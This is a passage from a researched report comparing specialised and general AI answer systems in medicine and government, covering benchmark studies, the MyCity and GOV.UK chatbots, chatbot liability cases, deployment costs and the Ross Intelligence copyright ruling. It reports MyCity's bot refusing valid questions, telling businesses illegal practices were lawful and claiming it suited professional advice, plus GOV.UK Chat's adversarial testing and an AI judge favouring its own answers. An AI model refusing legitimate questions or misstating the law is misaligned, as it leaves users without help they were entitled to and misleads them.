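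The win difference of 24.7 compares physicians' ratings of accuracy, so it doesn't mean that OpenEvidence was right 24.7% more often. A physician who found two answers correct could still rate one somewhat more accurate, and that counted as a win. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers rated "much better", OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 9.6 points. The win difference also doesn't measure how many answers were wrong, because a system can win every comparison by being less wrong than its rivals.

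Two of the five measures, source quality and ease of checking, are hard to interpret because physicians who saw no citations still rated them. For source quality, they must have relied on how the text referred to its sources ("guidelines recommend..."). On ease of checking, physicians who judged the same pair of answers agreed barely more than expected by chance.

Showing the citations raised OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy from 24.7 to 35.7 points, although the text of the answers was the same. The difference could be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap. Physicians may also trust an answer more when it comes with references, or they may have recognised OpenEvidence by its citation style. The median physician spent about two minutes on each comparison, which is too little time to open and check the references. Unlike the Stanford team's study of legal tools, neither June study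 checked whether the cited sources supported the answers.

Answer length also affected the ratings. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and it did not trail on accuracy when its answer was longer. But length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, and it led on accuracy by 17.2 points even when its answer was shorter.

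### Who asked the questions and who ran the survey

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped design the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the study's authors is affiliated with the company. Feng fixed the statistical analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. The team has published all the questions, answers and ratings, so outsiders can check this study more thoroughly than the NYU one.

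OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Those who responded may like the product more than those who didn't. Feng and colleagues tried to limit this bias by recruiting physicians who had never had an account, who made up almost half of the group. They rated OpenEvidence 22.6 points ahead on accuracy, compared with 33.8 among its users. Familiarity with the product may therefore have added to the lead, but it does not account for most of it.

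The source of the questions is a more serious problem, because in each study the kind of product that had collected the real questions won. Doctors probably bring OpenEvidence the questions it handles well and take others elsewhere. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a teaching hospital, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, but rewrites a tricky case for a general model when he wants a second opinion. The NYU queries have the same problem, since they came from people who had chosen to ask a GPT chatbot.

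Still, the questions can't explain the whole conflict, because both studies also used HealthBench. In the first, AI judges marked answers against checklists, and OpenEvidence trailed every general model by at least 14 percentage points. In the second, physicians compared pairs of answers to 187 HealthBench questions and preferred OpenEvidence, which led by 14.1 points on accuracy. The studies sampled different HealthBench questions and used different versions of most of the systems, but the method of judging may matter as much as the questions.

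The checklists may have hurt OpenEvidence more than the AI judges did, because a checklist penalises every expected point that a short reference answer omits. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best. They were much less reliable about the rest of the ranking, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

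In a critique published in *Nature Medicine* later in 2026, Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati also argue that the limited benchmarks restrict what can be concluded from the first study.

### NOHARM and the danger of leaving things out

A third team, mostly at Stanford and Harvard, looked for advice that could injure patients. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, began with 100 cases based on written requests from primary care doctors to specialists at Stanford. The team revised the study thoroughly in 2026. For each case, physicians reviewed a long list of possible actions, 4,249 in all, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action on a scale from 1 to 9:

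- 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm.
- 1 means that taking it could cause severe harm.
- 4 to 6 means that the benefit is uncertain.

An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her to an allergist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with extra medication and a slower infusion.

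Wu and colleagues tested 20 general and medical models and four clinical tools that search reference sources. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the four clinical tools had the lowest rates. As a group, they also scored highest across all recommendations under each of three sets of instructions. Instructions that asked for complete advice improved the general models' results but worsened the clinical tools' results, probably because their makers had already tuned them to give complete advice.

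AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) announced that the company's own tool had come first, ahead of OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health. These are evidently the study's four clinical tools, so it apparently did not rank UpToDate Expert AI. Two weeks earlier, Mullie (2026) had celebrated Doximity's result in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe errors among the four, so the order gives a buyer little guidance.

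The lead over general models also seems to have grown since the first version of the study. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* reports that version's scores as 62.3% for AMBOSS, 59.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 59.0% for Glass Health, which put one general model ahead of one of the clinical tools.

NOHARM is the strongest independent evidence in favour of clinical tools with reference libraries, but it does not establish what the libraries contributed. The study describes querying the general models through an API but does not mention web search. If those models answered without searching, a frontier model with a search tool might have closed some of the gap. The study also did not evaluate citations.

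More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an essential test. This complicates the case for abstention, which loses no points under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing in every case would create a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any model. A refusal is safer than doing nothing because the doctor can still look elsewhere or call a specialist. But an incomplete answer gives the doctor no sign that something is missing, and a tool that answers only from the passages it finds may leave out whatever the search missed.

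The reported share of omissions may be too high, because the automated marker often penalised answers that implied an action without stating it. Its judgments otherwise matched those of physicians about as well as physicians matched each other.

The team also checked for contamination, which the NYU researchers could not do for MedQA. The team published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. To see how contamination would affect scores, they fine-tuned MedGemma 1.5, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, on the published cases. It then scored almost perfectly on those and much worse on the private ones. None of the ranked systems showed that pattern.

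A side experiment in NOHARM may help explain why the June studies conflict. The researchers entered the original 100 cases by hand into several clinical products, and wherever they could compare, the results were worse than through an API. The two rounds were up to two months apart, so the products may have changed in between. Still, the NYU team had typed its queries into OpenEvidence by hand, while Feng and colleagues used an API, partly to avoid the formatting errors and cut-off text that copying from a web page can cause. These errors would lower a product's marks for clarity and completeness, which were among OpenEvidence's main weaknesses in the NYU study.

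### A later test with laboratory reports

Another independent test, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), was in Chinese. It gave ten systems three kinds of task: multiple-choice questions on guidelines, short cases with a stated question, and real laboratory reports to interpret without being told what was wrong. Physicians wrote the marking criteria and linked each medical claim to a passage in a guideline or textbook.

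All ten systems got at least 311 of the 319 guideline questions right. OpenEvidence came seventh on the short cases, with 36.3% of the available points, but first on the laboratory reports, with 44.7%. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, came first overall and OpenEvidence second, just ahead of the general model Kimi-K3.

The general models had no added retrieval, and the criteria often required an answer to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline. These conditions favour a system built to cite, though the criteria may also have lowered OpenEvidence's score when it relied on international guidance. Zhao and colleagues say that two medical systems are too few to settle whether specialised tools are better.

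The guideline results matter more for the advocates' argument. Systems that could recall almost every guideline recommendation rarely connected the right one to a patient's results. On the laboratory reports, they earned on average 77% of the points for spotting relevant findings, but only 16.5% for matching them to evidence and 16% for recommending what to do next. They lost some of those points because the scoring required named sources, which the prompts did not mention. But even when a curated library supplies the guideline, the model still has to recognise that it applies.

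### Evidence on patients

No study has shown that OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI or a general chatbot improves patients' health more than the others. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who studies AI in health care, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems will improve outcomes. Vishwanath and colleagues had also called for clinical trials that measure patient outcomes.

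The closest evidence is a randomised experiment within NOHARM that measured doctors' written plans. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 American generalist physicians and gave each six NOHARM cases. The physicians could use ordinary references but no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and anything they liked, including commercial clinical tools, for the other two. Specialists' ratings of the possible actions determined the scores.

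Physicians wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI. They still scored below frontier models working alone, partly because they left out many of GPT-5.4's good recommendations. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the model's alone. Physicians who used the chat window averaged fewer than two messages per case.

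Experts in this experiment passed over correct advice, which is the opposite of the problem Acemoglu addresses when he argues that a tool for assisting experts need not be flawless because they will catch its errors. The experiment does not show whether a curated tool would have helped more than GPT-5.4. Only some of the resources that physicians chose for themselves were associated with better plans, and the physicians who used those resources may have differed in skill or had easier cases.

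Rodman, also a senior author on NOHARM, told Spichak that nobody expects a reference work to affect patient outcomes by itself. That is a fair standard for a tool that looks up a drug dose, but less convincing for NOHARM, where the same products had to recommend a full plan for a particular patient. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who says he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from frontier models, told Spichak it would be "crazy" to follow all its recommendations for every patient.

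## Government chatbots limited to official guidance: New York's MyCity and GOV.UK Chat

A lawyer using Westlaw or a doctor using OpenEvidence may spot a wrong answer, but people who ask a government about rent, tips or tax usually don't know the rule. New York City and the British government built chatbots for these people that were meant to answer only from official pages. New York's chatbot told businesses they could do things that were illegal, and the city took it down in early 2026. Britain's opened to the public the following month. Both ran on commercial AI services rather than small models trained for the job, so they are evidence about vetted sources and refusal rules but not about model size.

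### MyCity from launch to shutdown

The New York chatbot went online in September 2023 as part of MyCity, Mayor Eric Adams's portal for city services. The city promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", including advice on avoiding fines.

In March 2024, reporters from The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, tested New York's MyCity chatbot. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a reprint of their investigation, reports that the bot said landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, restaurants could refuse cash, employers could take workers' tips and funeral homes could conceal their prices. One reporter once got the right answer about vouchers, but when ten staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one. A small note on the page warned of occasional errors and suggested checking the links,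 but many answers had no links.

Adams kept the bot online and promised to fix it. The city added a more prominent warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

By 2025 the bot was also refusing questions it should have answered. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), it replied to a question about business rubbish collection that it knew only about "New York City government topics", then gave a detailed answer when the auditors asked again. It failed on "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but could answer once the auditors put the words in the usual order. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could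 also change the result. The auditors point out that such a bot serves people with learning disabilities or limited English worst.

The city and its auditors disagreed about how poorly the bot performed. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback, while the city divided the negative ratings by all the questions and got about 2%. Neither figure measures the error rate, since annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating and users who left none may not have noticed a mistake. The city also claimed over 95% accuracy. The auditors recalculated this from the city's data for August and got 84.8% to 92.7%, depending on the week.

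Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said cutting it could save around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### Why two of the answers were wrong

The bot's wrong answers could have come from a missing page, a misread page, or the model relying on its general training instead of the retrieved text, all common causes of errors in retrieval systems. Microsoft, whose Azure service powered the bot, declined to answer The Markup's questions. Outsiders can only infer the cause because they saw the answers but not the passages behind them.

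The MyCity chatbot's wrong answer about housing vouchers most likely came from a page missing from its collection, a gap the model filled from its general training. Quartz pointed out that the city's own website described discrimination by "lawful source of income", which includes rental assistance, as illegal since 2008. The model is unlikely to have misread a rule stated so plainly. But the bot's collection came from the Department of Small Business Services, and a rule for landlords may have been on another department's pages. Federal law generally lets private landlords refuse vouchers, so a model without the city's page would tend to answer that they can.

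The MyCity bot replied that there were "no regulations in New York City that require businesses to accept cash", but the city had passed one, Local Law 34, in 2020. The model is unlikely to have misread an official page, because governments rarely publish lists of rules that don't exist. Its training text probably contained plenty of support for the claim, since no federal law requires private businesses to take cash and the statement was true of New York until 2020. It is unclear whether the page on the 2020 law was missing or the model didn't use it. In either case, a bot that finds no rule in its pages should answer that it found none, not that none exists.

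Better models still make retrieval errors. *CIVI* (2026) tested ten frontier models that could search the web on questions about government in Canada, the United States and Australia. It attributed 72.1% of the failures to retrieval rather than to gaps in the models' knowledge.

### GOV.UK Chat from prototype to app

The Government Digital Service (GDS) runs GOV.UK, the British government's main website. In July 2023, two months before MyCity's bot went online, GDS built its first chatbot prototype, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and passages retrieved from GOV.UK. GDS tested the prototype in three internal phases, including one in which colleagues tried to break it, and then with a dozen users. It then invited 1,000 more users to try it.

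In a survey of 157 users, nearly 70% found GOV.UK Chat's answers useful. But expert assessors judged that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK, and found a few fabrications, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The Government Digital Service (GDS) report *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) adds that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK brand. GDS kept the chatbot private.

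Two public pilots followed. The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) announced the first, a web pilot for people who use GOV.UK to run a business. Its 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. In the second, in late 2025, 641 people tried the chatbot in the GOV.UK phone app and asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. By then the chatbot ran on Anthropic's Claude.

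The Government Digital Service (GDS) report *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. In the app pilot survey, 73% of users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but GDS analysed only 45 responses, so these percentages probably represent 33 and 29 people. Both are about the same as in 2023, which suggests that user satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy.

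GDS made the chatbot available to all app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026). *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that month. In August GDS still called the chatbot experimental and had not yet put it on the website.

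### What happens to a question

DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025, and Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) together describe the checks before and after the model writes an answer:

1. A pattern-matching program rejects any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number.
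2. A language model sorts the remaining questions. It picks out greetings, requests for advice, and harmful or irrelevant questions, and each type gets its own kind of reply. If a question is ambiguous, the chatbot asks the user to clarify it.
3. For a genuine question, a search program looks through about 100,000 of GOV.UK's 700,000 or so pages. GDS leaves out types of document that are likely to contain personal data, and ranks current, authoritative guidance higher.
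4. Claude writes an answer from the passages found, with links. If they cover only part of the question, it gives a partial answer.
5. A language model checks the draft for advice, tone, language and quality. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

GOV.UK Chat declines questions that fall outside published guidance, requests for advice, and anything that depends on a person's government records. GDS's stated rule is that a partial answer or none is better than a misleading one. Refusing reduces coverage, and in the latest pilot the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. It resisted all 508 attempts to trick it into inappropriate replies during the two pilots, although DSIT acknowledges that nobody can guarantee this will continue.

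The final check might miss a false statement of law written in a suitable tone. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) suggests a stricter check that tests each answer against the law itself. For MyCity, one such test would be whether the answer implies that an employer may keep staff tips, which section 196-d of New York's Labor Law prohibits. The paper estimates that a chatbot like MyCity would need about 2,000 of these tests, most of them irrelevant to any one question.

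The Government Digital Service (GDS) considered smaller and more specialised models. The archived government page *GOV.UK Chat* explains that retrieval suits frequently changing guidance better than fine-tuning does. When a reader of the GDS post called a general model "huge overkill", the lead product manager, Sam Dub, replied that the team uses smaller models wherever possible. He told another reader that the team had also tested open-source models and chose the model that gave the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed. GDS has not published the scores, so the size of the chosen model's advantage is unknown.

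### How GDS measured accuracy

The 90% figure comes from review by both people and software. Subject experts and content designers from GDS and other departments read samples of real conversations and reviewed 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot. The team also reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions from the app pilot.

For automated tests, the team wrote questions with an ideal answer for each, and a language model compared the chatbot's reply with the ideal one. Two of the measures are factual precision, the share of the reply's statements that are correct, and factual recall, the share of the necessary facts that the reply includes. If the ideal answer on a childcare benefit contains five facts and the chatbot gives four statements, three of which match, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. The team also measured groundedness, which is whether the reply sticks to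 the retrieved pages.

An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and GDS says many "inaccurate" answers covered only part of the question. This test is stricter than the one behind MyCity's 95%, which the city calculated from only some of the questions asked. However, staff from GDS and other departments were grading the government's own product, and the published figure does not separate harmless omissions from dangerous errors.

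If the 90% accuracy rate applies to the 88% of questions that receive an answer, then about 79 of every 100 questions within scope get an accurate answer, 9 get a flawed one and 12 get none. GDS reported the same performance after the quiet launch, so the chatbot may have given up to 1,300 flawed answers to the first 15,000 questions.

Outside testers have concentrated on tax, one of the most popular subjects. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people who can't afford an adviser, tried common questions in May 2026 and found accuracy below 90%, though on a small sample. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) gives no percentage. The tax lawyer Dan Neidle told The Times that the chatbot gave misleading answers on tax-free childcare and capital gains tax, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026).

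GDS also says that its chatbot scores higher on government questions than popular AI assistants, but gives no figures. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute tested general models on similar questions and found that they rarely indicated when they lacked an answer. This makes GDS's claim plausible, but the institute did not test GOV.UK Chat.

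### The choices that set the two apart

| | MyCity | GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The city gave auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test | Internal trials, then pilots with up to 1,000, 10,136 and 641 users |
| When the pages lack an answer | At first it answered anyway; later it also refused valid questions | Clarifying question, partial answer or refusal |
| Content | One department's business pages | Guidance from across government on one site |
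| Warnings | A small note, later a disclaimer that users had to accept | Three introductory screens, and links with every answer |

Testing probably mattered most. In 2023 both governments had chatbots that made serious mistakes, but only New York had released its chatbot to the public. GDS waited more than two years, and in that time it changed models, search methods and refusal rules. Some of the improvement came from better commercial models, which New York could also have used.

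MyCity made these kinds of mistakes because its pages came from the department for small businesses, while business owners' questions also involved housing rules, state labour law and, for funeral homes, federal regulations. GOV.UK brings together guidance from many departments, and its publishing system sends each new or revised page to the chatbot's search index.

The warnings are harder to judge. The Government Digital Service (GDS) found that brief notes on a start page did not work, so it introduced timed messages that users had to acknowledge. GDS's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that just under 80% of research participants then understood that answers could be wrong. Before the change, some had believed that answers drawn from GOV.UK could not be inaccurate, or that they would notice any mistake. Vetted sources can thus make people less careful, even though the model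 still makes errors when rewriting them. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) says that one of the 2026 app's three screens tells users to check answers against the linked pages.

### Who answers for a wrong reply

At a panel discussion in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the New York commissioner whose department helped build the MyCity bot, brought up a recent case against Air Canada and said, "That can't happen to government."

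The case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died. Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The same reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said.

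In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. The adjudicator called Air Canada's argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

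German courts have since reached similar conclusions. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that a chatbot's false claims that a cosmetic clinic's doctors were specialists counted as the clinic's own conduct (Härting, *A chatbot gone astray*). The ruling is not final, since the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026). Later that month the Munich regional court held Google directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI search summaries (LG München I, 2026). It rejected the defence that users can check for themselves (Schneier and Sanders, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026).

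These rulings offer limited help to someone misled by a government. The German cases concerned unfair competition and harm to companies' reputations, not compensation for a user who acted on a bad answer. *Moffatt* did compensate a user, but it is a small-claims decision, and the tribunal based the duty of care on the relationship between a business and its customer. The decision mentions no warning on Air Canada's chatbot, so it leaves open whether a prominent warning would have made Moffatt's reliance unreasonable. Courts in England have not yet decided whether a chatbot's owner owes a duty of care, according to Jasper Wong in Counsel magazine, who thinks existing Supreme Court rulings point towards liability.

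In practice, users bear the risk of wrong answers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's record for GOV.UK Chat lists no route of appeal, on the grounds that the chatbot only summarises guidance and makes no decisions. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group warns taxpayers that they remain responsible for following the rules and advises them to keep screenshots of the answers.

### A correct page and a wrong answer

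LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to return their heating payment. It replied, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." People must repay if their total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so the answer is right for someone who lives on the pension alone but wrong for someone who also earns £5,000 from a part-time job. The reply then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance, but a reader with that extra income who stopped at "No" would have been misled.

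The chatbot also told LITRG that giving a house to a sister is free of capital gains tax. That is usually true of a home the giver has always lived in. If the gift is a second home that has risen in value, the tax office generally treats it as a sale at the market price, and tax may be due. New York's voucher rule also has an exception, for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives, so the correct general answer would be wrong for some landlords.

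Official guidance covers such cases with conditions, and readers have to work out which ones apply to them. A chatbot that turns the page into a direct answer does that step for them, often without the necessary facts. GDS's clarifying questions are meant for unclear wording, but the pension question was clear. It lacked a fact that the user had no reason to mention without knowing the rule. A chatbot could use the retrieved page to ask about other income, as a good adviser would.

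A chatbot could avoid the problem by declining every question about a user's own situation, but most people come to a government website with that kind of question. GOV.UK Chat answered this one despite its rule against giving advice. GDS hopes eventually to pass users on to advisers who, unlike the chatbot, can see their records.

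## Who pays for a narrow system: costs, data rights and competition

Taxpayers fund GOV.UK Chat, which answers from pages civil servants had already written. A hospital, law firm or trade association that wants its own narrow system has to pay for the content as well as the software. It then has to persuade people to use the system when most of them already have access to a general chatbot.

### Five kinds of cost

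In the United States, anyone may copy court judgments and federal statutes, but copying edited collections usually requires a licence. *OpenEvidence at $50M/year growing 30% MoM* (Asplund) puts the price of UpToDate, a medical reference, at $500 per seat.

Someone has to notice when a guideline in the database has changed, replace the old version and settle contradictions like the ones Ren found in the midwives' documents.

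Adapting a general model costs almost nothing if written instructions are enough. Training Amazon's B1ade-1B to answer from passages took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, while training BloombergGPT from scratch cost an estimated $2.67 million.

A company that hosts a model charges by the token, so a system costs nothing to run while nobody is using it, but an organisation that rents its own processors pays for them day and night.

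**Testing it.** Staff have to compare answers with sources, and do it again whenever the model, the search program or the collection changes.

### A hospital group with 100,000 questions a month

Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 clinicians who each ask five questions on 20 working days a month. It could run a small model itself or pay for a hosted general model, with the same collection behind either. The staffing, salary and rental figures below are invented for illustration:

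- The collection holds 2,000 documents that the group wrote or may copy freely. Specialists review each one twice a year, at an hour and a half per review. That is 6,000 hours a year, or about four full-time jobs.
- A specialist costs $150,000 a year and an engineer $180,000, including benefits.
- Specialists also check 500 answers a month, at ten minutes each.
- Each question sends the model 5,000 tokens (instructions, question and retrieved passages), and the model writes 1,000, including any reasoning that the user doesn't see.
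- The small model has about 8 billion parameters and runs on two rented graphics processors, one of them a spare, at $2 an hour each for 730 hours a month.
- Looking after those machines takes a quarter of an engineer's time. Adapting the model takes one engineer two months, once a year.
- The search program and the user interface cost the same in every case, so the comparison leaves them out.

Among hosted models, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra (ModelIndex, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). At the cheap end, GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50 for the same amounts of input and output (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026).

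At 100,000 questions a month, the hospital group sends 500 million tokens and receives 100 million. Fable 5.2 costs $8,000 a month (500 × $8 + 100 × $40), and Luna costs $100 (500 × $0.10 + 100 × $0.50).

| Monthly cost | Self-hosted small model | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and updating the collection | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Testing answers | $7,800 | $7,800 | $7,800 |
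| Adapting the model | $2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Running the model | $6,670 | $100 | $8,000 |
| Total | $66,970 | $57,900 | $65,800 |

Pay for the specialists who maintain the collection makes up 75% to 86% of each total. Even if the group needed only half as many specialists, their pay would still be by far the largest cost.

The small model and Fable 5.2 are close enough in cost that a different assumption could change which is cheaper. The small model costs $9,170 a month regardless of volume, while Fable 5.2 costs 8 cents a question, so the two break even at about 115,000 questions a month. At a million questions a month, Fable 5.2 would cost $80,000, more than the specialists, and self-hosting would save about $70,000 if the two processors could handle the load. Long hidden reasoning would raise Fable 5.2's cost per question, while discounts for repeated input, such as the fixed instructions,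 would lower it.

Luna is much harder for a small model to beat on cost, since self-hosting breaks even at about nine million questions a month. OpenAI markets Luna for summarising, extracting information and answering straightforward questions, which is most of what a model does in a narrow system. The hospital group would still have to test whether Luna sticks to the passages, but the small model would need the same test. Cost is therefore a weak reason to self-host at this volume, and privacy or a lack of internet access, as in the clinics Ren had in mind, is a better one.

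Hosted models are also getting cheaper quickly, while the specialists' salaries are not falling at a comparable rate. Luna costs half as much per input token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes a price war in which Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at 20% below GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable.

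The group could buy a curated collection instead of maintaining one. If $500 a seat is a yearly price, 1,000 seats of UpToDate would cost about $41,700 a month, somewhat less than the four specialists would. That price covers only the finished product, and the right to feed UpToDate's text into the group's own model might cost more. UpToDate's publisher can offer this price because it spreads the cost of its physician editors over many hospitals, while a hospital that curates its own collection pays the full cost for 1,000 users.

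### What Ross Intelligence copied

Ross Intelligence tried to avoid much of the cost of expert labour by using work that Westlaw's editors had already done. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded the company to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from judgments. The search engine wrote no text of its own, so it could not have invented a case. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, an opinion for a US federal appeals court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how Ross trained the search engine.

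Ross had about ten million judgments, all free of copyright, but it lacked examples of which passages answer which questions. So it hired LegalEase, which wrote around 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant".

The memo writers based many of their questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a case. Thomson Reuters' editors write them under detailed guidelines and link each to the passage it came from. For example, a headnote might state that a landlord who knows of a broken stair is liable for a fall, and the memo would ask whether such a landlord is liable. The "great" passage in a memo was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's model therefore learned from the editors' wording and from their judgment about which passage mattered.

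Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed in early 2021 while the case continued. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute for a trial, but he changed his mind in February 2025 after comparing 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the judgments. For 2,243 of the headnotes, he concluded that the question was so similar to the headnote, and so different from the judgment, that no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

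Ross argued that this was fair use, which allows some copying without permission. US courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. Bibas found that the nature and amount favoured Ross, partly because its users never saw the headnotes. He gave more weight to purpose and market effect because Ross had used the headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw, as Legal Tech Monitor (2025) reports. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, no US court had previously decided whether AI training was fair use.

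On 29 September 2026 the appeals court agreed with him on both originality and fair use. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched to it.

Rights-holders and their critics disagree about how far the ruling reaches. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) expects it to hurt companies that train chatbots on copyrighted work. Authors Alliance (2026) argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection to a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea. A headnote that restates a rule of law in nearly the court's own words could be unprotected for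 that reason.

In its petition for the full appeals court to rehear the case, Ross argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026. According to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026), Ross now plans to take the case to the Supreme Court, which accepts few of the cases it receives.

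The ruling is a problem for builders of narrow systems because it counted against Ross that its narrow product did the same job as the database it had copied from. A company that trains a general chatbot on headnotes could argue that the chatbot serves many other purposes, and no US appeals court has yet decided that point. A start-up can still use the judgments and pay lawyers to write original questions, but that brings back the expense. The case also did not settle whether a tool may retrieve a copyrighted passage at answer time and show it to the user, since Ross displayed only judgments.

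### General chatbots with a licensed database attached

An owner of a curated database can also rent it to a general chatbot. The usual technique is a connector, a piece of software that lets a chatbot send requests to a database it does not hold. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in late 2024 and that Google's Data Commons service also uses. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot how a company's debt has changed since 2022:

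1. The data publisher runs a server that offers a few functions, such as "find company" and "get balance sheet", each with a description of the inputs it needs.
2. The analyst has already switched the connector on and logged in with a subscriber's account.
3. The model reads the descriptions, picks "get balance sheet" and fills in the company and the years.
4. The publisher's server checks the subscription, runs the query on its own database and sends back the figures.
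5. The model writes an answer from the figures and links to them.

The publisher keeps its database and can charge per user or per request. The model receives only what the server returns, and a correction to the database reaches users at once.

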